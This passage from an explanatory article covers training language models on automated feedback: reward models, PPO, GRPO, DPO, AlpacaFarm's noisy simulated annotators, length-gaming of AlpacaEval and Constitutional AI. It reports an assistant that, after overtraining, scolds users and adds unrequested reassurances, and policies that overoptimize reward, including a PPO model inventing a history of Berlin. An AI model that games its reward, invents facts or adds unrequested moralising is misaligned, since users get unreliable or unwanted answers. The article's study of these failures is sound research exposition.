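# Training language models on automated feedback, from AlpacaFarm to fact-checking rewards

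## How a language model is trained on feedback

Training on automated feedback means adjusting a language model with a signal that another model or a program computes. Earlier methods relied on labels from people. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Developers first train it to predict a very large amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues passages fluently but makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name, then continues into online gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base, answers the same prompt in two plain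 sentences.

Developers turn the rambling model into the concise one through post-training, much of which relies on feedback, meaning some measure of how good an answer is. Human feedback is expensive. Lambert puts the price of one human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, compared with less than a cent for a label from a frontier model. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) add in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that once a model nears human level in a domain, human labels may carry too little information to improve it further.

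Modern work on training from human feedback began in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between clips of play. Researchers applied the method to language models from 2019, and OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) established the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that ChatGPT made famous. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, also from 2022, used a language model to supply the preference labels and introduced the name reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). AlpacaFarm (2023) is a simulator that replaces crowdworkers with prompted language models. Since late 2024, a growing share of the effort has gone into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mainly mathematics and code.

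### One prompt through the loop

The model in training, called the policy, might be given the prompt "When did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?" It assigns some probability to every possible reply, so four samples can give four different texts. One might give the correct year, 1911, while two give 1903, the year of her first prize, and one gives 1921. A scorer grades the four replies, perhaps 1 for the correct one and 0 for the rest, or compares them two at a time. An update algorithm then slightly changes the policy's parameters to make the better replies more probable and the worse ones less probable. The updated policy then gets the next batch of prompts, and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of steps.

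Lambert points out that this is far from textbook reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes many actions and each one changes its situation. Here an episode is usually one prompt and one complete answer, and the reward covers the whole answer. This is a drawback for accuracy, because a biography with eleven true sentences and one invented date gets a single number that doesn't identify the date as the error.

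The loop rarely starts from the raw model. Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. The loss is the one from the first stage of training, the negative log-probability of each token, but it counts only the tokens $y_t$ of the answer and skips the prompt $x$:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

InstructGPT used on the order of ten thousand examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), most written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, most written by other models. SFT gives the model answers to copy but no examples of what to avoid, and a person or another model has to write each answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

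### From comparisons to a score

A comparison yields a preference pair: one prompt, two answers, and a label saying which is better. To turn many pairs into a score, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden strength $r$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their strengths:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

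Two answers with equal reward $r$ are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent. A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. To build one, developers usually take a language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number. They then train it on pairs of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$. The trained reward model can score new answers without further labelling.

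Liu and colleagues stress that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt does not change any predicted preference. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning on its own, and no score marks the boundary between false and true answers. Even when both answers in a pair are wrong, one is labeled as preferred.

Some set-ups replace the reward model with a judge, which is a language model prompted to score or compare answers, or with a program that returns 1 when a test passes and 0 when it fails.

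### What the training maximizes

Any such score is a stand-in for quality, and a policy that pursues it without restraint will find answers that score well and read badly. The usual restraint is a penalty on distance from a reference model, normally the policy as it stood after SFT. The objective is to maximize expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

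The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers the policy produces. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows fast as the policy puts more probability on text that is very unlikely under the reference model. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, which limits how much the reward can rise but also limits overoptimization, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for falls.

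This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β), and $Z(x)$ rescales the products so that they sum to one. Dividing the objective by −β gives a quantity to minimize, which equals the KL divergence between the policy and this reweighted distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$. The $\log Z(x)$ term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is the reweighted distribution.

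Suppose the reference model answers the Curie prompt with the correct year, 1911, 25 percent of the time, with 1903 50 percent of the time and with 1921 the remaining 25 percent. With a reward of 1 for the correct year, 0 for the others and β = 0.5, the correct answer's weight grows by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and its probability rises to 71 percent. With β = 0.1 it passes 99.9 percent. If the scorer mistakenly rewards 1903 instead, then at β = 0.5 the probability of 1903 rises to 88 percent and that of 1911 falls to 6 percent, because the formula favors whichever answer is rewarded, whether or not it is true. A reply with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, and a very rare one needs a large reward to become common. Real training only approximates this solution, and because all prompts share the same parameters, a change on one prompt also affects others.

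### Algorithms that use the score

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest reward, $\arg\max_i r(x,y_i)$. It involves no training, but each query requires generating $n$ answers. Rejection sampling adds a training step in which the developer fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answers with the ordinary SFT loss. Lambert reports that successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, and that the method is very widely used but very poorly documented. Repeating rejection sampling, with the improved model generating each new round of candidates, is called expert iteration.

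Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also learns from the losing answers. It needs an advantage $A$, which measures how much better an answer turned out than expected, and it gets the expectation from a second network trained to predict reward. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the sample. PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

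Once the probability of a token from a good answer has risen by more than a fraction ε, clipping sets the token's gradient to zero until the next batch, which removes the incentive to increase the probability further.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from DeepSeek, keeps the clipping and drops the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's own average:

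$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The four Curie answers have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the correct one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four gave the same wrong year, every reward would equal the mean and the prompt would give no signal about which answer to prefer. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

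Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and the idea is to run the exact solution backwards. Solving it for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the pairs alone:

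$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(s(y_c) - s(y_r)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big(\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $s(y)$ measures how far training has raised an answer's probability above its level in the reference model. The loss falls as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores widens, so both probabilities can drop as long as the rejected answer's drops faster. The freed probability then goes to text that appears in neither answer. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning did slightly better than DPO in several comparisons, and that the choice among DPO's many variants matters far less than the starting model and the data. For automated feedback, the main question about the data is who or what produced the labels.

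### Where the signal comes from

An automated signal can draw its information from a stronger model, from the policy itself, or from something outside both, such as documents or the output of a program. The names of methods don't reliably show which source they use. Yang and colleagues apply "self-improvement" to any training loop that runs without continuing human labelling, even if it includes teacher models and verifiers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes more sharply between intrinsic rewards, which come entirely from the model's own confidence or agreement among its answers, and external rewards, which come from text corpora, program runs or proof checkers. This scheme covers tasks with verifiable answers and has no separate category for feedback from a stronger model.

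A judge stronger than the policy can pass on knowledge through its labels. Suppose the policy usually gives 1903 as the year of Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize, while the judge prefers answers that give 1911, the correct year. Whenever the judge compares an answer that gives 1911 with one that gives 1903, its label trains the policy to give 1911 more often. But a preference label carries at most one bit of information, and it only compares two answers that already exist. A stronger model transfers far more through distillation, in which it writes the answer and the weaker model learns to imitate the text.

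When the policy grades its own answers, the feedback adds no new facts. Training can still help, since a model may pick out the right year more reliably than it generates it, and training can then carry that ability into its ordinary answers. The improvement is limited to what the model already has. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 mathematics problems one at a time, rewarding it for its own confidence. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the answer the model already favoured, right or wrong. On the other three, the favoured answer changed, in one case from right to wrong. With one small model and 25 problems, this is more an illustration than a measurement, but it matches what the exact solution would suggest when the reward follows the model's existing probabilities.

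Rewards from outside sources avoid that limit because they do not depend on the policy's beliefs. A proof checker applies the same rules however capable the model becomes, and He and colleagues consider such rewards more promising for long training runs. The nearest equivalent for factual claims is a program that looks them up in documents. Such programs usually rely on a language model to split the answer into claims and decide whether a passage supports each one, so their accuracy still depends on how well that model reads the documents.

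### False statements and unwelcome ones

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact and that is false or lacks support in the evidence. "False" and "unsupported" can come apart: a checker that consults only an encyclopedia will count a true but obscure claim as a hallucination. To measure the problem in long answers, researchers break the text into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement, and compute factual precision:

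$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{\text{atomic claims that the evidence supports}}{\text{all atomic claims in the answer}}$$

A biography with 12 claims, 9 of them supported, has a factual precision of 0.75 and a hallucination rate of 0.25. For short questions, the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers. Omissions don't lower factual precision, so a one-sentence biography with one true claim scores a perfect 1. An abstention ("I don't know") contains no claims, so whoever runs the evaluation has to decide how to count it.

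Whether an answer is true does not depend on whether anybody likes it. A user may dislike a true statement because it is curt or corrects him, and may enjoy a false one. Lambert contrasts a request for a poem about an optimistic goldfish, which can be judged on almost nothing but preference, with a question about who the president is, which has a right answer. Preference pairs record both kinds of judgement in the same format. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", who had left office. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The annotator chose the second answer, which was correct but also longer, more cautious and more polite, and the label does not record which of these qualities led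 to the choice. A reward model fitted to many such pairs will reward truth only to the extent that truth coincided with the labellers' other tastes in the data.

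## AlpacaFarm's simulated human annotators

In early 2023, a university group that wanted to compare PPO with best-of-n sampling had to pay crowdworkers for thousands of preference labels, pay them again to evaluate each finished model, and write training code that the large laboratories had not published. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simulator to make such comparisons cheap. Prompted language models replace the crowdworkers, both labelling the training pairs and judging the results. A researcher tries several methods in the simulator, picks the best one and retrains with it on labels from people. In a conference talk, Dubois and colleagues compared the simulator to a gym environment, a simulated world in which reinforcement learning researchers test their algorithms.

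AlpacaFarm uses simulated annotators to find out which training algorithms work. Its goal "is not to train a good model with simulated data", whereas Constitutional AI was intended to train a model on AI labels. A good simulated annotator for AlpacaFarm therefore leads a researcher to the same conclusions as human annotators would, including conclusions about how training goes wrong.

### The data and the 13 annotators

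The instructions come from the dataset used to train Alpaca, an instruction-following model that Stanford researchers had released that March. It holds 52,000 instructions with example answers. Dubois and colleagues assigned 10,000 of them to SFT, 10,000 to preference pairs, and 20,000 without labels to algorithms such as PPO that need fresh prompts. They used another 2,000 for development and kept the last 10,000 in reserve. The policy is Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. After SFT on the first 10,000 instructions, it writes two answers to each instruction in the preference set, and an annotator picks the better one.

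The simplest simulated annotator is a single prompt to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, containing a guideline and a few worked examples. It matched people's choices about as well as another person did, but was far more consistent than people. Crowdworkers disagree with one another, and the same person may judge similar pairs of responses differently on different occasions.

To imitate disagreement between people, Dubois and colleagues built 13 annotators from five prompts for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differ in their examples, output format and the number of answer pairs they present at once. One GPT-4 prompt instructs the model to prefer long answers, and another instructs it to prefer short ones. The team randomized the order of the two answers in each pair because the models tended to pick whichever came first. ChatGPT sometimes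 replied that neither answer was better, so the team lowered the probability of words such as "Neither" and "Both". Most of the disagreement among the annotators came from differences between the three underlying models.

### What a 25 percent flip does to a preference

The pool alone does not imitate one person's inconsistency. For that, the simulator reverses a quarter of the training labels at random. If the pool prefers answer A with probability $p$, the label in the training data favours A with probability

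$$p' = 0.75\,p + 0.25\,(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5\,p$$

AlpacaFarm randomly flips 25% of its simulated preference labels, which turns a true preference of 0.80 into 0.65. The better answer still wins more than half the time, but its margin over an even split halves, from 0.30 to 0.15. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap that corresponds to a preference $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.62. Even a unanimous preference becomes 0.75, so the reward model would never learn a gap larger than $\ln 3$, about 1.10, even with unlimited data.

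Flipping a quarter of the labels is equivalent to replacing half of them with coin tosses. The simulator therefore has to query a language model for only half of the pairs, which cuts the price of 1,000 training labels from $12 to $6.

The change in reward scale affects how PPO should be tuned. Dubois and colleagues settled on a KL coefficient β of 0.02 for PPO with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. They warn that suitable values depend on the scale of the rewards and on when training stops. A coefficient tuned in the simulator can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten for training with human labels, even if the algorithm chosen in the simulator is the right one.

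### The methods and the test

AlpacaFarm came with working code for six methods, and a later revision of the paper added DPO. PPO, best-of-n sampling, a single round of expert iteration and Quark use a reward model trained on the preference pairs. Quark sorts the policy's samples by reward and trains on the top group under a KL penalty. The other two of the original six learn from the pairs directly. Binary FeedME applies ordinary SFT to the preferred answer of each pair. Binary reward conditioning puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of every answer during training and supplies the "good" marker at test time.

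For evaluation, each model answers 805 instructions, and the 13 annotators compare its answers with those of Davinci003. Labels are not flipped at this stage because uniform noise would not change the ranking. The instructions come from five public test sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. They range from asking about the causes of the Great Depression to asking for a rap version of Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. Privacy terms prevented Dubois and colleagues from releasing real queries from the Alpaca demo, so they chose a mixture that resembled those queries. Simulated win rates on 200 real queries closely followed those on the public mixture (R² of 0.97).

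The table shows win rates against Davinci003 in percent. The team trained and evaluated its own models in the simulator for the simulated column and with crowdworkers for the human column. Standard errors are below two percentage points.

| Model or method | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| DPO | 46.8 | not run |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
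| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Quark | 35.6 | not run |
| Binary reward conditioning | 32.4 | not run |
| Davinci001 | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 7B, no fine-tuning | 11.3 | 6.5 |

Most of the improvement came from SFT, which raised LLaMA 7B's win rate with human judges from 6.5 to 44.3 percent. PPO added another eleven points. Two methods that skip the reward model did no better than the SFT model they started from, but DPO, which also skips it, tied with PPO in the simulator.

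### How closely the simulator matched people

To compare the simulated annotators with humans, Dubois and colleagues recruited 34 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70 percent of the time. They later dropped one worker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. Dropping that worker was ordinary quality control against random clicking, but it also made the human labels slightly less independent of the models they were meant to check.

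The evaluation pool agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers on 65 percent of pairs, compared with 66 percent for a fourth crowdworker and 68 percent for a single GPT-4 prompt. A thousand labels cost $300 from crowdworkers, $12 from the evaluation pool and $6 from the noisy training pool. Having crowdworkers label the preference set cost $3,000, and having them evaluate each further model cost $242.

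The near tie between 65 and 66 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because people often disagreed with each other on these pairs and a very crude rule does almost as well. In *AlpacaEval*, a later evaluation tool from the same group, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) scored an "annotator" that always picks the longer answer. It agreed with the human majority 62.2 percent of the time, compared with 65.7 percent for a single person. But when they used the same rule to rank nine models, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.27 with the human one. Agreement on individual pairs therefore gives little assurance about conclusions drawn from many pairs, and AlpacaFarm's purpose depends on those conclusions.

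It matters more whether the simulator ranks methods as people do. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.98. The crowdworkers put PPO above ChatGPT and the smaller SFT model above the larger one, and the simulator reversed both pairs but otherwise gave the same ranking. But part of that 0.98 comes from easy distinctions, such as placing GPT-4 above an untuned LLaMA 7B. Among only the six models that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves, the correlation is 0.94, which is the value produced by swapping one pair of neighbours. It is encouraging that the simulator put PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration in the same order as the crowdworkers, but six models are too few to show how often it would misrank a new method.

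### Why the noise was necessary

A single GPT-4 prompt is cheap and agrees with people as often as the pool of 13 annotators does. Dubois and colleagues justify the pool and its flipped labels by their ability to reproduce overoptimization, in which the win rate first rises with the reward and then falls. They ran PPO for more steps, or drew more samples for best-of-n, and plotted the win rate against the average reward. With human labels, PPO peaked after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps, and best-of-n did best at around 16 samples. Labels from the noisy pool produced the same rise and fall.

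With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate did not start to fall. Best-of-1024 also scored far higher than PPO, although the crowdworkers preferred PPO. A researcher who relied on this less noisy simulator would have chosen the wrong method and trained for too long.

The difference lies in how well the reward model can learn from 10,000 labels. A consistent annotator follows a pattern that a network can pick up easily, so the reward stays close to the annotator's real preference even as the policy's answers change. Random flips favour neither answer, so they would not alter the lesson of an unlimited dataset, but they leave much less information in a limited one. Even on a clear-cut pair, a label with a 25 percent chance of reversal carries at most

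$$1 + 0.75\log_2 0.75 + 0.25\log_2 0.25 \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

instead of one bit. The reward model then fits some of the accidents in its data, and further optimization finds answers that score well because of those accidents.

Dubois and colleagues also measured inconsistency, the rate at which one annotation differs from the majority of three others. The rate was 0.35 for people, 0.10 for the single GPT-4 prompt, 0.26 for the pool without flips and 0.43 for the pool with flips. To separate the two sources of noise, they trained reward models on labels from the pool and from the single prompt, each with and without flips. Without flips, win rates kept rising with the number of samples, even for the pool, so most of the effect comes from the flips and little from the variety of prompts.

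AlpacaFarm set the noise rate at 25 percent because that was the smallest rate tried that produced a downturn. Since the noise was adjusted until overoptimization appeared, this result does not independently confirm the simulator. It does show that noise somewhat above the human level is enough to cause overoptimization, which supports the paper's hypothesis that inconsistent labelling explains part of the overoptimization seen with human annotators.

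Other researchers have since used this set-up to study overoptimization. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimization* (2024) adopts the 25 percent label noise to make its data more like real-world labels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) replaces human labellers with AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained on the crowdworkers' labels. In its experiments, overoptimization shrank over four rounds of new labels and retraining but did not disappear.

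### A faithful simulator makes a poor teacher

Dubois and colleagues also tested what happens if a developer skips the last step and deploys a model trained in the simulator. Crowdworkers compared each model's outputs with Davinci003's. PPO with human labels won 55 percent of these comparisons, PPO with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50 percent, and PPO with labels from the noisy simulator won 43 percent. The SFT model that all three started from won 44 percent. The best result without PPO was 51 percent, from best-of-16 sampling with a reward model trained on human labels.

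The gap between 43 and 44 percent is within the margin of error, so the noisy labels probably did no harm, but the crowdworkers saw no improvement. In the simulated evaluation, PPO had improved on the same SFT model by ten points, from 36.7 to 46.8 percent. The simulator's ranking of methods carried over to people, but it overestimated how much the model had improved.

The paper describes this result as a tradeoff between faithfulness and performance. A faithful simulator has to reproduce the inconsistency of human labellers, because it affects which methods succeed and when they begin to fail, but the same inconsistency makes the labels worse for training a model. A developer who wants to train on automated feedback should therefore prefer the single consistent annotator, even though its results are a misleading guide to training on human labels. Dubois and colleagues add that even then,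 performance may not transfer reliably to human judges.

The GPT-4 prompt was more consistent than the crowdworkers and agreed with their majority about as often as a single crowdworker did, yet its labels produced a model five points weaker. This may be because random mistakes by different people tend to cancel out over 10,000 pairs, whereas a language model with a mistaken preference repeats it on every pair where it applies, and training then teaches that preference to the policy. The comparison also favours the human labels, because crowdworkers from the same pool supplied the training data and judged the outcome, so some of the five points may reflect tastes that these workers shared. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

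### Longer answers and unchecked facts

The most visible change in the trained models was that their answers got longer. The SFT model averaged 278 characters, and best-of-16 sampling raised that to 570. For PPO, the main text gives 637 "tokens", but the appendix lists 637.7 characters after 20 steps in the simulator. Characters must be the correct unit, because the models could not generate more than 300 tokens. After 80 steps, the average was 863 characters. Training on human labels had a similar effect, with PPO averaging 683 characters after 40 steps.

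The annotators favored this added length, with crowdworkers choosing the longer answer 62 percent of the time and the simulated annotators 64 percent. They chose answers with lists 69 and 63 percent of the time, respectively. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model named them in a single sentence. After PPO, the model gave a similar list with a sentence or two of explanation under each item, which many users would find more helpful.

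Length also explains why crowdworkers preferred a 7-billion-parameter PPO model to ChatGPT. To keep the answers comparable, Dubois and colleagues had told ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters, and its answers averaged 333. In AlpacaEval, which has no such limit, ChatGPT won 89 percent of its comparisons with Davinci003, and the PPO model won 44 percent.

None of these win rates measures whether the answers are true. The researchers asked crowdworkers to consider accuracy among several questions, including helpfulness, natural language and personal taste, but ultimately told them to follow their own preference. They expected each comparison to take less than a minute, which leaves little time to look anything up.

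An example in the AlpacaFarm appendix shows that a win rate can miss factual errors. Asked "Who made Berlin?", the SFT model answered in one sentence that the German people did. After PPO on simulated labels, the model wrote a long, invented history in which the "Tubal and Jabal tribes" arrive around 2300 BC, Celts found the city, and the Romans conquer it and rename it "Berlinium". The version trained on human labels did better, but it called Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, a mayor. One prompt can't show that PPO raised the hallucination rate, and the team did not count atomic claims before and after training. But longer answers give the model more opportunities to make false statements, and neither simulated nor human annotators reliably penalized them. Dubois and colleagues say they do not know how much of the improvement came from style and how much from accuracy.

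### Limits of the evidence

Every model in these experiments started from LLaMA 7B, and every test was a single, fairly simple instruction with no follow-up. The human judgements came from at most 16 crowdworkers, and the paper's discussion of its limitations gives the number as 13. The methods could rank differently with larger models, long conversations or different annotators.

The simulator also relies on an annotator much stronger than the model being trained. GPT-4 could recognize many errors in the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model. A developer training a frontier model has no such annotator, and AlpacaFarm provides no evidence about what happens when the annotator is no better than the model whose answers it labels. Dubois and colleagues left that case to future work.

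### From simulator to leaderboard

The evaluator, AlpacaEval, soon became more widely known than the simulator. It keeps the 805 instructions in slightly simplified form and removes the noise, since a benchmark should give the same result each time. It also replaces the 13 annotators with one GPT-4 prompt at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove random variation, and raises the limit on answer length from 300 to 2,000 tokens. Version 2.0, from January 2024, uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the baseline, and records the judge's probability of preferring each answer instead of a yes or no. A full evaluation takes about three minutes and costs less than ten dollars.

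AlpacaFarm had not corrected its simulated annotators' preference for long answers because people shared it, but developers could exploit that preference on a public leaderboard. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easy this was by comparing GPT-4 Turbo with itself and changing only the requested style. Asking for as much detail as possible raised its win rate from 50 to 64.3 percent, while asking for concise answers lowered it to 22.9 percent.

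Their remedy estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of equal length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, in which the probability that model $m$ beats the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ is

$$\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b \;+\; \phi\,\tanh\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\text{std. dev. of the difference}} \;+\; (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

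The first term captures the overall quality of the two models, the second the difference in length between their answers $z_m$ and $z_b$, and the third how hard the instruction is. Because tanh flattens out, a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The corrected win rate is the average predicted win rate over the 805 instructions with the length term set to zero. Suppose a model wins 60 percent of the time with answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the fitted φ is 1. Ignoring the third term, its log-odds are 0.41, and the length term contributes tanh(1) = 0.76. Removing the length term lowers the log-odds to −0.36 and the win rate to 41 percent.

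The correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rate to between 41.9 and 51.6 percent. An earlier version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose 20 places on the leaderboard, while several open models that had had preference training and wrote long answers dropped eight. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, but with a p-value of 0.07, the increase could be due to chance. A developer can game the corrected score by cutting most answers down to a few characters. This raised the win rate of a deliberately damaged GPT-4 from 3.7 to 25.9 percent. An extra penalty in the regression lowered the inflated rate to 12.2 percent, still a gain of 8.5 points.

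Researchers still use the benchmark to judge models trained on automated feedback. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports both the raw and the corrected win rate, and the choice between them can change a conclusion. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on a simple rule based on model size, and the paper attributes the first model's low corrected score to that extra length.

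Small differences on such leaderboards mean little. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran AlpacaEval 2 ten times with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge at temperature zero and found that 5.3 percent of individual verdicts flipped between identical runs. The leading models stayed the same in every run. But on the leaderboards in the study, four to six of every nine neighbouring positions were too close to tell apart, mainly because the benchmarks contain too few prompts.

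Even after correction for length, the win rate does not measure whether answers are true. The *AlpacaEval* documentation warns that automatic judges give more weight to style than to content such as factual accuracy, and that the crowdworkers who produced the validation data tended to do the same. In a sample verdict, the judge compares two answers about how the US states got their names. One traces Alabama to a Choctaw phrase for "thicket clearers", and the other to one for "plant gatherers" or "herb gatherers". The judge preferred the first answer, citing its bold headings, clear structure and wider range of examples, and did not mention that the answers disagreed.

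## Preference labels from another language model

Unlike AlpacaFarm, RLAIF uses a language model's preferences to train the model that users receive. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why. They used a list of 16 written principles instead of human labels of which answers were harmful.

### Critique, revision and comparison

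The process starts with a model that has been trained on human feedback to be helpful and will help with almost anything. When a user asks how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app. Bai and colleagues then instruct the model to write a critique identifying anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. Next, they tell it to rewrite the answer, and the new version calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it. They run this cycle four times per prompt, each time with a randomly chosen principle. They then fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions from every round, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

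Bai and colleagues read samples from their 52-billion-parameter model and found that many of its critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated, although the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique made no noticeable difference. The team kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow, but if a large model revises about as well without a critique, the critique is weak evidence of why it made a particular revision.

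In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model then receives the conversation, one principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B). An example principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label is the pair of probabilities the feedback model assigns to (A) and (B), rescaled to sum to one. A reward model learns from these labels, and reinforcement learning proceeds as in RLHF.

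The reward model still learned from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, alongside 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples in the prompts and 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and their labels had trained the helpful model that wrote the critiques. The AI labels covered only answers to harmful prompts, so they gave the reward model no information about accuracy on ordinary questions.

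Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels. Some of that advantage may come from a change in instructions. Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply when both were harmless, but the people who produced the older training labels had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion. The change also shows the method's practical appeal, because a developer who changes the objective can edit a principle and relabel the data by machine.

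After too much training on the AI reward, the assistant scolded users or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

### From two probabilities to a reward

Constitutional AI mixed human and AI labels in one reward model, so it did not show how well either would work alone. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran the same pipeline once with human labels and once with AI labels. They usually used the large version of Google's PaLM 2 as the judge and trained the extra-small version as the policy. They tested the results on summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue.

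The labelling prompt contains, in order, instructions, optional worked examples, the source text, the two candidate answers and an ending such as "Preferred Summary=". The researchers take the probabilities that the labelling model gives to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to sum to one. Because the model tends to favour one position over the other, they repeat the query with the answers in reverse order and average the results. If answer A gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, its final label is 0.6.

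The researchers can also prompt the judge to explain which answer is better, then add the explanation to the prompt and read off the two probabilities as before.

A label of 0.6 is a soft label, and it trains the reward model differently from a plain verdict for A. Let $q$ be the label and $\Delta$ the gap between the two rewards. The loss is

$$L = -q\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B)$$

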